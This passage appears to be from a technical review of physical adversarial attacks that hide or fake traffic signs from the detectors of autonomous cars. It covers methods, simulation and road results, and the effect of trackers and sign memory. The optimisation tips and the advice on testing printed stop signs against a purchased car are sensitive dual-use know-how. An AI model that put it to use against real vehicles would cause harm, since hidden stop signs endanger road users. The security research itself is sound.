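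α × (box confidence) + β × (stop-sign probability) + c / (difference between the inner values)

where α, β and c are weights. Minimising it lowers the scores and drives the inner values apart, so that fewer features of the stop sign reach the final layers.

The team also suspected that detectors use the pole and roadside setting to recognise a stop sign, and its tests supported this. Against YOLO v3, the stickers succeeded in 100% of frames when the sign was indoors without a pole, and in 53% when it was outdoors on one. The program therefore collected suitable street photographs as backgrounds and placed the sign where a real one would be. It also limited the texture to weakly saturated colours, which print more accurately.

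In head-on tests at distances of 5 to 25 m, using realistic backgrounds raised the attack's success rate against YOLO v3 from 31% to 53%, and also disturbing the model's inner layers raised it to 60%. Wang and colleagues (2024) list the reported score as 60.5%.

The texture worked better at long range. Averaged over four viewing angles, it fooled YOLO v3 in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 m and 70% at 10 to 15 m. The detector found an unaltered sign viewed head-on in 93% of frames at 20 to 25 m and in all frames from 5 to 20 m, so the texture caused most of the misses.

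The team also filmed the sign on a phone while driving past it, starting 25 m away. At 30 km/h (19 mph), the stickers succeeded in 72% of frames on a straight road and 60% at a crossroads where the car turned left. A car at that speed can stop within about 6 m, so the video includes the stretch where it would have to start braking. At 35 mph, it would have to start braking within the first 5 m of the filmed approach.

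How well the stickers worked on other detectors depended on the model used to design them. Outdoors, stickers designed against Faster R-CNN fooled other detectors in 58 to 78% of frames, but those designed against YOLO v3 mostly did so in less than 20%.

For appearing attacks, Zhao and colleagues dealt with the conflict between distances by dividing the texture. They optimised the centre of the poster for close views and the whole poster for distant ones. They did not divide the texture this way for hiding attacks.

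### Fooling the Eyes: simulating a moving camera

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE), added blur and reduced resolution to the random transformations to imitate a shaking camera and a distant sign. They attacked YOLO v5, which predicts 25,200 boxes for a 640 × 640 pixel image. Most of those boxes contain other objects or only part of the sign, and their gradients don't help the search. For hiding attacks, the program kept only boxes that overlapped the sign well, then concentrated on those with the highest confidence scores.

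Jia and colleagues also found that the search often failed to converge when the sign was small in the image. They still included small signs, but made the sign large in most of the random views. This probably made the search easier but the texture less effective at long range, where a car first has to recognise a sign.

The tests used a 40 km/h speed-limit sign rather than a stop sign because the car available to the team recognised only speed limits. The team trained YOLO v5 on Chinese traffic signs and filmed in sunshine, under cloud and at night. Hiding the sign worked best in sunshine. Under cloud, the success rate fell to 50% at 25 to 30 m when the sign was viewed roughly from the front. At night, it fell below 70% at 10 to 15 m, which the team attributed to reflections.

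In the road test, with the car driving at 20 to 30 km/h from up to 30 m away in sunshine, the hiding texture succeeded in 96.48% of 824 frames. Wang and colleagues list a reported score of 98.8%. Neither figure applies to stop signs. When Wang and colleagues tested the method on a stop sign in their 2023 study, it fooled YOLO v5 in 41.0% of frames, averaged over distances up to 45 m.

The hiding texture also fooled four other detectors in 71 to 98% of frames. Jia and colleagues had trained all of them on the same collection of signs, which may have helped. Making the 40 sign read as 60 worked in 92.87% of frames on the road but transferred badly to other detectors, working in 59% of frames on Faster R-CNN and none on a detector called CenterNet. The team argues convincingly that hiding a sign only requires erasing its features, whereas changing its label also requires imitating those of another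 sign.

When the team drove a 2021 car past the altered sign, the car's display did not show the speed limit. Later tests on four commercial cars did not reproduce this result.

### What a model-level success rate averages over

Later papers quote scores of 98.8% for FTE, 63.5% for RP2 and 60.5% for SIB. These scores are not directly comparable because the tests that produced them had little in common.

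| Attack | Sign | Detector | Outdoor filming began at | Outdoor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 stickers | Stop | YOLO v2 | 9 m | 63.5% |
| *ShapeShifter* | Stop | Faster R-CNN | 61 m | 1,216 of 1,217 frames |
| SIB | Stop | YOLO v3 | 25 m | 60.5% |
| FTE | 40 km/h limit | YOLO v5 | 30 m | 98.8% |

Even repeating a test under similar conditions could change the score. RP2, SIB and FTE had no public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks for their 2024 study from the papers and the original researchers' advice. Using the same models and distances, they got scores close to the originals for RP2 (60.5%) and FTE (98.7%), but their score for SIB was 84.5%, 24 points higher than reported.

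A model-level success rate measures the share of frames in which the detector is fooled, so it depends on which frames the video includes. Starting the camera farther away adds frames in which the sign is small, and detectors often miss small signs even without an attack. When Wang and colleagues retested RP2 in a 2023 study, YOLO v2 missed the altered sign in 71.2% of frames, averaged over nine distance ranges from 4 to 45 m. In five of those ranges, all beyond 20 m, it never detected the ordinary sign either. Between 5 and 20 m, the stretch they considered critical for braking, it missed the altered sign in 33.1% of frames. Their figures for the ordinary sign imply a miss rate of 32.5% over the same stretch, so the texture had almost no effect there.

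Teams also counted successes differently. Jia and colleagues counted a frame as a hiding success only if the detector would have found the ordinary sign, which removes some of this inflation. For label changes, they excluded frames in which the detector missed the ordinary sign from the total. Confidence thresholds varied too. ShapeShifter's tests counted any stop-sign score of at least 0.3 as a detection, but the version of Faster R-CNN in the RP2 transfer test had a default threshold of 0.8. A sign scoring 0.7 would therefore count as hidden in the RP2 test but as detected in ShapeShifter's tests.

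The rate also doesn't reflect the order of the frames. Suppose a texture fools the detector in 60% of frames and the camera takes 20 frames a second. If each miss is independent, the chance of hiding the sign for a full second is 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. If the misses come in one block, the same 60% might hide the sign for several seconds. Real misses tend to cluster by distance, but a car's designer can't work out from a single percentage at what distance the misses occur or how long they last.

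Zhao and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this. They reported the overall success rate and the best rate in any 100 consecutive frames filmed from more than 10 m away. For most of their sticker designs, the best rate was above 90% outdoors. At 30 frames a second, 100 frames last 3.3 seconds, but a car at 35 mph covers the last 25 m to a sign in 1.6 seconds, enough for only 48 frames.

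## 2022 to 2023: full driving simulations in which the car still stopped

By 2022, several teams had printed stop signs that detectors missed, but none had checked whether a complete driving system would fail to stop at one. Only 7.4% of the camera object detection work surveyed by Shen and colleagues included a test of the car's driving. Two studies from the University of California, Irvine, then tested altered signs in simulations that included a tracker, planner and brakes. With the attacks as originally published, the car almost always stopped at the line, even when the detector missed the sign in most frames.

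### How a tracker adds and deletes a sign

A tracker keeps a list of the objects it treats as present, and the planner responds only to objects on that list. The tracker adds a sign after the detector has found it in H consecutive frames, which filters out stray false detections. It deletes the sign after R consecutive misses, so a shorter run of misses does not remove a real sign.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019; not the FTE team) cites a recommendation to set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate. Real systems often delete objects much sooner. Wang and colleagues took the following settings from Baidu Apollo, Autoware (another driving system) and the research literature.

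| Source of the setting | H | R | Time to delete a sign at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Apollo | 4 | 6 | 0.3 s |
| Autoware | 3 | 5 | 0.25 s |
| Research literature | 4 | 40 | 2 s |

Suppose a texture makes the detector miss the sign in 90% of frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that the detector misses the sign in six given consecutive frames is 0.9⁶, or 0.53, and for forty frames it is 0.9⁴⁰, or 0.015. The texture would therefore have about an even chance of removing the sign from Apollo's list within six frames, but would rarely do so if R were 40.

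Jia and colleagues made this argument for a camera taking 30 frames a second, where R is 60. Even an attack that succeeds on 98% of frames has only a 30% chance of causing 60 misses in a row. They concluded that no existing attack was reliable enough, although ShapeShifter had come close to 100% in its road test.

Keeping a sign off the tracker's list is much easier than removing it. If the detector misses the sign in 90% of frames, the chance that it finds the sign in four given frames in a row is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A texture that works from the moment the sign comes into view can therefore succeed with a fairly ordinary miss rate. If it starts to work only when the car is closer, the tracker has probably already added the sign, and the texture has to cause R misses in a row before the car needs to brake.

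Once the tracker has deleted an object, it needs H new detections to add it again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) shows the effect of such a delay in a simulation of a car following another vehicle. When the perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as new when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The cars collided in 27.3% of runs.

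Jia and colleagues also developed an attack that exploits tracking. It shifts the detected box slightly to one side instead of just erasing it. The tracker registers the shift as movement and predicts that the object will keep moving that way, so the next correct detection no longer matches the prediction. In edited video clips, fooling the detector for three consecutive frames succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only erased the box. They demonstrated this on vehicles, whereas the two stop-sign studies tested only hiding attacks.

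### PASS: violations only at 10 mph

Shen and colleagues built PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security) so that different teams could test attacks under the same conditions. It connects driving software to LG's SVL simulator. In the stop-sign test, a car approached a junction on a straight urban road at 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 mph. The software processed 20 frames a second, with H set to 4 and R to 40. The planner calculated the distance the car needed to stop at a gentle deceleration of 3.4 m/s² and started braking when a tracked sign came within that distance. If the tracker deleted the sign while the car was slowing down, the planner sped the car up again.

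The team tested ShapeShifter on Faster R-CNN, RP2 on YOLO v2 and SIB on YOLO v3. It rendered the ShapeShifter and RP2 signs in the simulator. The rebuilt RP2 sign fooled YOLO v2 in 66.4% of frames, close to the original 63.5%. The team could not reproduce SIB's published results, so it discarded detections at random, at the rates published for each distance and angle (32 to 94%).

Shen and colleagues report ten runs for each of 48 configurations of attack, software version, speed, light and weather. RP2 and SIB caused no violations. ShapeShifter caused violations only at 10 mph, and only when the software relied on the camera alone to detect the sign. In those configurations, the car drove past the sign without stopping in every run. They give these figures for ShapeShifter in sunshine at noon, with one of the camera-only software versions.

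| Speed | Frames missed within 10 m | Frames missed within 30 m | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 91.3% | 67.4% | 100% |
| 15 mph | 99.8% | 60.4% | 0% |
| 20 mph | 100% | 68.6% | 0% |
| 25 mph | 100% | 69.2% | 0% |
| 30 mph | 100% | 71.2% | 0% |

The model-level success rate within 10 m was lowest at 10 mph, the only speed at which the car ran the stop sign. ShapeShifter worked best at close range. Judging by the figures, at 30 mph Faster R-CNN missed the sign in at most about a third of frames between 20 and 30 m, so the tracker had added the sign before the texture took full effect.

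For the texture to work, the tracker had to delete the sign before the car reached the braking distance given by the stopping formula. The last detection therefore had to come at least R frames before that point. This assumes that the sign stands at the stop line and that the car holds its speed until it has to brake.

| Speed | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² | Last detection must be beyond, with R = 40 | Last detection must be beyond, with R = 6 |
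|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3 m | 12 m | 4 m |
| 15 mph | 7 m | 20 m | 9 m |
| 20 mph | 12 m | 30 m | 14 m |
| 25 mph | 18 m | 41 m | 22 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 53 m | 30 m |

At 10 mph, the detector missed the sign in 50 consecutive frames, during which the car covered about 11 m, and the tracker deleted the sign in time. The detector also missed the sign in 50 consecutive frames at 20 and 25 mph, but the car still stopped, so these misses presumably came when it was barely moving or already standing at the line.

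The result at 15 mph probably depends on the choice of R. With Apollo's setting, the tracker would delete the sign in time if detections ended 9 m away. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 99.8% of frames within 10 m, so a car with that tracker might well have run the sign at 15 mph too. At 30 mph, the texture would have had to work from 30 m away, even with Apollo's shorter memory.

Light and weather made little difference at 25 mph, the only speed at which the team varied them. RP2's success rate within 10 m ranged from 56.7% under cloud to 66.6% in rain, ShapeShifter's stayed above 99%, and the car stopped every time.

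Including the stop sign in the map mattered more. In two versions of the software, only the camera could report a stop sign. One estimated the distance to the sign from the car's GPS position on a detailed map, and the other from the height of the sign's bounding box in the camera image. ShapeShifter caused violations at 10 mph with both. In a third version, the map also contained the stop sign, and the software merged this entry with the camera's detections. The car then stopped in every run. Shen and colleagues call this fusion, but it combines a camera with a map, and they did not test a second sensor such as lidar. The benefit depends on a correct map entry, so this version would not help at a junction where the map has none.

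### Comparing the simulator with a road

These results come from simulated images, so the team checked whether a detector responds to them as it does to real ones. They printed the ShapeShifter sign, fixed it over a portable stop sign on a closed dead-end road, and drove towards it at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 m) with a phone on the windscreen. They made 20 drives with the sign in different positions and compared each with a single simulated drive on a similar road. The detector's confidence scores on the road and in the simulator correlated at 0.75 on average (range 0.62 to 0.80).

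Shen and colleagues consider this sufficient for testing such attacks. The agreement is encouraging, but correlation only measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. For example, simulated scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 would correlate perfectly with road scores of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. Yet with ShapeShifter's threshold of 0.3, the detector would miss the sign in every simulated frame and find it in two of the three road frames. Some correlation is also likely because the sign grows in both videos as the car approaches. The comparison covered one attack at one speed and did not test braking.

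The YOLO v2 results are a reason for caution. In the simulated runs with RP2 at 30 mph, the detector missed the altered sign in 49.8% of frames within 20 m and 45.8% within 30 m, so it must have detected the sign in more than half of the frames between 20 and 30 m. In Wang and colleagues' later road footage, the same detector never detected even an ordinary sign in that range. Differences between the cameras may explain part of this gap, but it is large enough to change whether the car stops in time. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 30 mph has to start braking 26 m before the line, so with the detection range from the road footage it would have overrun the line at an ordinary sign.

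### Feeding road footage into the simulation

In 2023, Wang and colleagues dropped the simulated images from the test and used their roadside footage of ordinary and altered signs instead. They divided the approach to the sign into nine sections, ran each detector on at least 400 frames per section, and recorded how often it found the sign. Earlier teams had often filmed while heading straight for the sign, which a car in its lane does not do.

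The researchers then drove a simulated car through SVL's version of San Francisco at 25, 30 and 35 mph. At each frame, the program took the sign's true position from the simulator and randomly dropped the detection at the miss rate measured on the road. If a detector had missed the sign in 60% of frames in a section, each simulated detection there had a 60% chance of being dropped. The tracker, planner and controller then used the remaining detections.

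This keeps the detection rates realistic, but the car's motion no longer affects the images. The detection rates are the same at 25 and 35 mph, with no extra blur at the higher speed. The test is closed-loop only in that braking changes the car's distance from the sign, which determines the detection rate that applies.

The simulations tested five pairs of attack and detector, with ten runs at each speed. No attack caused a violation when the car reliably stopped for an unaltered sign. This excludes YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph, where the car sometimes ran an unaltered sign.

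The model-level success rates averaged about 45%, so there seems to be a wide gap between fooling the detector and affecting the car. Part of the gap comes from how Wang and colleagues counted successes. The table below compares the altered signs with ordinary ones, weighting the nine road sections equally, as they did. The figures for ordinary signs follow from their detection rates.

| Attack and detector | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Added by the texture |
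|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% | 4.8 points |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% | 8.6 points |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% | 8.8 points |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% | 15.0 points |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% | 5.2 points |

RP2 has the highest success rate, but its texture added the fewest misses, because YOLO v2 could not detect even an ordinary sign beyond 20 m. Researchers still cite the figure without this qualification. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the misdetection rate of over 70% as an example of a highly successful attack that failed to affect driving, and uses it to argue for closed-loop tests on real hardware. The argument for such tests is sound, but the RP2 result supports it only weakly, because the texture barely affected the detector.

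The other attacks reduced detection mostly while the car was still far enough away to detect the sign later and stop. Braking from 30 mph at 6.0 m/s² takes at least about 15 m. SIB reduced YOLO v3's detection rate from 80.1% to 38.2% between 20 and 25 m from the sign, but the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m. The car covers those last 5 m in about seven frames, which is usually enough for four detections in a row.

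The Faster R-CNN result is weak evidence of how well an attack designed for that model would work. Wang and colleagues tested a sign from SIB's designers on a different trained version of the detector, and it had no effect closer than 40 m. They suggested that the attack may have transferred poorly.

### SysAdv: designing the texture around braking

Wang and colleagues argued that the attacks had failed partly because their designers optimised them for the wrong views. Their own method, SysAdv, keeps the existing attack algorithms but changes the sizes at which the sign appears during optimisation.

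The weighting follows from the pinhole relation, with L for the sign's real size, D for its distance, f for the focal length and s for its size in the image:

s = L × f / D

A car that starts at distance D₀ and travels at speed v, with a camera taking η frames a second, is at this distance after F frames:

D = D₀ − v × F / η

Replacing D with L × f / s and solving for F gives

F = (D₀ − L × f / s) × η / v

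The derivative of F with respect to s is the number of frames the camera takes for each pixel by which the sign grows:

dF/ds = η × L × f / (v × s²)

Only s changes during an approach at constant speed. To turn these frame counts into probabilities, SysAdv divides by their total, and the other quantities cancel out:

probability of size sᵢ = (1/sᵢ²) / Σ(1/sₖ²)

If the attacker uses just three sizes, 20, 40 and 80 pixels, the program draws them 76%, 19% and 5% of the time. The earlier methods would have given each size a third of the views. The weights don't depend on the car's speed or the camera's frame rate, so the attacker doesn't need to know either. They are based on the assumption that the car has not started to brake, which is reasonable for the stretch of road where a hiding attack has to work.

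SysAdv also excludes distances that can't affect the outcome, because the car is either too close to stop or too far away to detect even an ordinary sign. Wang and colleagues treated 5 to 20 m as the critical range for YOLO v2, 5 to 30 m for YOLO v3 and 5 to 35 m for YOLO v5. They converted distances into pixel sizes using camera data from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and placed the sign where it would appear in a real frame.

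They printed and filmed the new signs, then repeated the simulation. The table shows violation rates with each change alone and with both together.

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | 1/size² weighting only | Limited distances only | Both (SysAdv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
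| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose from zero to about 70%. Either change alone raised it to between 20% and 28%. The misses also occurred closer to the car. For FTE on YOLO v5, the miss rate between 20 and 25 m rose from 11.8% to 93.4%, while the average over the whole approach rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%.

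The 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph is one run out of ten, and it required a change to the attack. At that speed, the car can wait until it is 10 m away to brake hard, and the new texture caused only 4.3% misses between 10 and 15 m, so the car always stopped. Adding a total variation term, which favours smoother patterns, raised this to 42.1%, but again weakened the attack farther away, where the miss rate between 20 and 25 m fell from 93.4% to 23.8%.

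A hand calculation comes close to these violation rates. At 30 mph, the car takes about seven frames between 20 and 15 m, where it has its last chance to start braking. YOLO v5 found the SysAdv sign in 52.8% of frames there. With H at 4, a run of four detections can start at the first frame, or after a miss at the second, third or fourth. Its probability is

0.528⁴ × (1 + 3 × 0.472) = 0.19

This method predicts violations in 81% of drives, and the simulation gave 80%. For YOLO v3 at 25 mph, it predicts 51%, compared with 40% in the simulation. For the other combinations, without the extra smoothing, it predicts almost exactly 0% or 100%, as the simulation found. In these tests, the outcome seems to have depended on whether the detector could produce four consecutive detections in about half a second.

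### How much braking changes the result

Wang and colleagues also varied the tracker and the brakes for FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph.

| Tracker setting | Original FTE, braking at 3.4 m/s² | Original FTE, braking at 6.0 m/s² | SysAdv at 3.4 m/s² | SysAdv at 6.0 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 4, R = 6 | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| H = 3, R = 5 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| H = 4, R = 40 | 40% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

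The original attack caused no violations with hard braking but some with gentle braking. The finding that earlier attacks never affect driving therefore holds only if the car brakes about as hard as it can when it detects the sign late.

The gentle-braking figures are hard to explain. Stopping from 35 mph at 3.4 m/s² takes 36 m, but YOLO v5 found the original FTE sign in only 3.9% of frames between 30 and 35 m and in none beyond 35 m. A car limited to that braking rate should have overrun the line almost every time. The simulated car may have braked harder than the nominal rate. With gentle braking, an ordinary sign would probably also have caused some violations, because YOLO v5 found it in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m.

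SysAdv's average violation rate over these settings was 98%. But 35 mph was already its best speed against YOLO v5, so this average doesn't show that SysAdv would work as well at 25 mph.

The original attacks do not fail with every object. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with a pedestrian wearing an adversarial T-shirt, which is printed to hide the wearer from a detector. The original design led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the SysAdv version in 82%. At 35 mph, the original design caused collisions in 60 to 100% of runs, depending on the detector.

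### When misses come in runs

In Wang and colleagues' simulation, a miss in one frame did not make a miss in the next frame more likely, except that both frames usually shared the same distance section. *Seeing isn't Believing*'s rates in PASS worked similarly. On a real road, causes of misses such as glare on the sign or a poor match between the texture and the background usually last for more than a twentieth of a second.

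*The missing link* (2021), a safety analysis of automated driving, uses the example of an oncoming car whose surface reflects badly. The reflectance causes errors in one frame after another, so the errors are not independent, and multiplying their individual probabilities gives the wrong probability for the whole sequence. A printed texture is also a persistent cause of errors.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) had already used an alternative in the same simulator. Its model switches between a detecting state and a missing state, and the experimenter sets the share of time spent in each state and how long each typically lasts. The same overall miss rate can therefore come from many short gaps in detection or a few long ones.

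If a detector processes 20 frames a second and misses half of them, with each miss independent of the others, the average run of missed frames lasts two frames, or 0.1 seconds. For the average run to last a full second, each miss would need a 95% chance of being followed by another.

| Event | Independent misses | Average gap of one second |
|---|---|---|
| Six given frames in a row all missed | 1.6% | 39% |
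| Forty given frames in a row all missed | about 1 in a trillion | 6.8% |

At the same model-level success rate of 50%, a sign is about 25 times more likely to be deleted under Apollo's setting. *PEM* (2023), a later paper on such error models, illustrates the point with two vehicles, one that the detector misses often but briefly and another that it misses for a longer stretch. The longer miss can be more dangerous.

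Clustering makes long runs of both misses and detections more common, so it could help or hurt the attacker. Because of the longer runs of misses, Wang and colleagues may have underestimated how often the original textures could delete a sign from the tracker's list, but longer runs of detections help the tracker add the sign. In the SysAdv test with YOLO v5 at 30 mph, the miss rate in the last useful section was 47.2%. If each drive had produced either seven misses or seven detections in that section, the violation rate would have been about 47% instead of 80%. The true figure could lie between the two, and measuring it would require continuous videos of many separate approaches.

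The small number of runs adds uncertainty. If a car stops in all ten runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. For the SysAdv result of four violations in ten, the range is roughly 12 to 74%. These ranges cover only chance variation within the simulation, not differences in roads, cameras or weather.

*SlowPerception* (2024) used PASS with the CARLA simulator to study an attack that slows perception instead of hiding a sign. The researchers again injected measured errors, in this case delays recorded in physical tests, into the simulated software. Their attack caused collisions or stop-sign violations in 97% of runs on average, compared with none for two earlier attacks.

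Wang and colleagues designed SysAdv with white-box access to the detectors and did not test it on a real car. They left black-box attacks and commercial systems such as Tesla's to future work. A commercial car may also have a spatial memory, in which case a hiding attack must keep the sign from ever entering it.

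## 2024 to 2025: tests on commercial cars that remember signs

The 2022 and 2023 simulations combined research detectors with trackers whose settings the experimenters could look up and change. Manufacturers publish neither for cars on sale, so outside researchers have to drive a real car towards an altered sign and watch how it responds. Wang and colleagues tested four cars this way for their 2024 study, presented at a security symposium in San Diego in early 2025. Most of the altered signs failed to deceive the cars. While looking for the reason, the team found that three of the cars kept a sign in memory until they had driven past it.

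Two teams had already tested one car each. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried label-change attacks with speed-limit signs. They could see only the car's final reading, so they designed the signs against their own classifiers. They at first expected fewer than 5% to transfer, but their signs fooled the car in drive-by tests. The other test, by the FTE team, also used a speed-limit sign. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier teams tried each attack on a car only once.

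### Thirty combinations on a rooftop car park

The published list has five cars: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The team tested four of them and added the fifth to conceal which tested car was which, as it had agreed with the manufacturers. Car 1 recognised only stop signs, cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limit signs, and car 2 recognised both.

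Wang and colleagues rebuilt the sticker versions of RP2, SIB and FTE, the three hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They designed each one twice, once with YOLO v5 and once with Faster R-CNN as the public substitute model, which gave six altered stop signs and six altered 25 mph signs. They tested the signs on sunny afternoons on a rooftop car park with a 5 mph speed limit. Each drive began about 50 m from the sign, too far away for the car to recognise an ordinary one, and the team drove each combination three times.

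An attack on a stop sign counted as successful if the car's display did not show the sign before the car passed it. For a speed limit sign, the team checked the display as the car passed, because all three cars that read speed limits show a new limit only then.

| Car | Sign | Altered signs that worked | Car remembered a hidden sign for 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
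| 2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| 4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The cars recognised the ordinary signs on every drive. Two of the 30 combinations worked, which is the overall success rate of 6.7% that the study reports. Both were among the 12 combinations for stop signs, where the rate is 17%. They were RP2 designed against Faster R-CNN and SIB designed against YOLO v5, and each hid the stop sign from car 2 on all three drives. FTE never worked, although it had transferred best between research detectors.

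Wang and colleagues compare their 6.7% transfer rate with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The drop is real, but its size is hard to judge because the older figure is a share of frames, while the new one is a share of combinations tested over whole approaches.

Three drives are also very few. An attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. However, no combination gave mixed results, so chance probably mattered little under those conditions.

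The team estimates that its findings apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023, although its evidence on stop signs comes from two cars. To reach that figure, the team counted all sales of the five listed brands, including the brand it did not test, and assumed that one model represents all of its manufacturer's cars.

An attacker targeting car 2 could buy or rent one, print and test all six stop signs, and keep the two that worked. The owners of car 2 are therefore at greater risk than the low average over cars and textures suggests.

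### A sign that stays in memory after it has gone

To test the cars' memory, the researchers parked each car, showed it a roadside sign ahead for 1 or 3 seconds, hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past where it had stood. Car 2 kept the stop sign on its display until it passed the empty spot, then cleared it. In every speed-limit trial, cars 2, 3 and 4 displayed the limit when they passed the spot, up to a minute after the sign had disappeared, whereas car 1 never did.

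An ordinary tracker would have deleted the sign within about 3 seconds. The spatial memory in these cars seems to store a sign's position and type.

Spatial memory changes what a hiding attack has to achieve, because misses after the first good view of the sign no longer help the attacker. In the PASS simulations, ShapeShifter caused violations at 10 mph because the tracker dropped a sign that the detector had already found. A car with spatial memory would have kept the sign and, if its planner used that memory, stopped.

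The three cars stored a sign after seeing it for one second, the shortest view the team tested, so they may need much less time.

### SysHA: the chance of hiding a sign for a whole approach

Wang and colleagues wrote a formula, SysHA, for the probability that a hiding attack keeps working until the car has passed the sign. It divides the approach into segments of length ℓ. The texture hides the sign in a fraction fᵢ of the frames in segment i.

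Let t be the memory time, the shortest view from which the car can store a sign. At speed v, the car covers v × t metres in that time, so each segment gives it ℓ / (v × t) opportunities to store the sign. If the texture defeats each opportunity with probability fᵢ, its chance of getting through the segment is

fᵢ^(ℓ / (v × t))

One failure anywhere ends the attack, so the chances for all the segments multiply:

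SysHA = Π fᵢ^(ℓ / (v × t))

Conference slides by Wang and colleagues give an example with two segments. A texture hides the sign in every frame of one segment and in no frame of the other. The frame average is 50%, but SysHA is zero.

A more realistic case is the white-box version of RP2, which hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average. At 25 mph (11.2 m/s) with a memory time of 0.45 seconds, the car covers 5.0 m per opportunity. With 5 m segments, the exponent is about 1, so SysHA is the product of the segment rates. That product is about 0.65%, or one approach in 150.

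Much of the fall comes from multiplying the success rates of the segments. Even if the texture worked equally well in six such segments, its chance of fooling the detector in all of them would be 0.568⁶, or 3.4%. Uneven rates reduce the product further, because a single segment where the detector usually finds the sign is enough to ruin the attack.

The study reports 6.6% for this texture, ten times the 0.65% result, because it averages SysHA over several speeds and memory times. A faster car, or one that must see a sign for longer to store it, has fewer opportunities to do so, which makes the attack much more likely to succeed. Applying the formula to 0.65% gives these values for other settings.

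| Speed | Memory time 0.2 s | Memory time 0.45 s | Memory time 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.001% |
| 25 mph | 0.001% | 0.65% | 10% |
| 35 mph | 0.03% | 2.7% | 20% |

The six values for 25 and 35 mph average 5.6%, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the two with a memory time of one second. An average such as 6.6% is therefore a poor guide to any particular car. Any value in the table could apply to the commercial cars, because the experiment showed only that their memory time is no longer than a second.

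Filming from farther away can inflate the frame average but not SysHA, because at long range, where a detector misses even an ordinary sign, fᵢ is 100% and multiplies the result by 1. Wang and colleagues found that a design change could add more than 20 points to the frame average but only about 1 point at the level of the whole system.

The formula makes the strong assumption that all the frames within one opportunity act as a single event and that different opportunities are independent. At 20 frames a second, 0.45 seconds is nine frames. Suppose instead that each frame is independent and the detector misses 56.8% of them. If the car stores a sign only after nine detections in a row, the texture blocks a given opportunity more than 99.9% of the time. If one detection is enough, the texture blocks it only 0.6% of the time. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows which rule the cars use.

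A larger problem for stop signs is that SysHA counts any recognition before the sign, even a late one, as a failed attack. A texture that hides the sign until the car is 15 m away has a SysHA of zero, yet it would make a car at 35 mph overrun the line. To predict violations, the product should include only the segments where recognising the sign would still leave the car time to stop. That would raise the score of textures that work at long range.

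### Why memory makes a false sign easier

For an appearing attack, the car's memory works in the attacker's favour. Let aᵢ be the share of frames in which the model reports the false sign. The attack fails only if every opportunity fails, so the corresponding formula is

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − aᵢ)^(ℓ / (v × t))

In the two-segment example, an appearing attack that works in every frame of one segment and none of the other has a SysAA of 100%. With five opportunities and a 50% chance at each, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and an appearing attack in 97%.

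If both attacks have the same success rates and at least one full opportunity, hiding a sign is never easier than making a fake one appear. The chance of succeeding at every opportunity is no higher than the chance of succeeding at the hardest one, and the chance of succeeding at least once is no lower than the chance of succeeding at the easiest.

When a car remembers signs, the attack that succeeds in more frames can succeed in fewer approaches. In the FTE road tests, Jia and colleagues hid the speed-limit sign in 96.48% of frames but made the detector report a false one in only 60.48%. Suppose those rates applied independently to six segments of an approach, with one detection opportunity in each. Hiding the sign would have to work in all six segments and would succeed in 81% of approaches, while the false sign would have to work in only one and would succeed in 99.6%.

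The four-car experiment tested only hiding attacks, so its conclusion about false signs came from the formula. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said in a UC Irvine press release (2025) that memory made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

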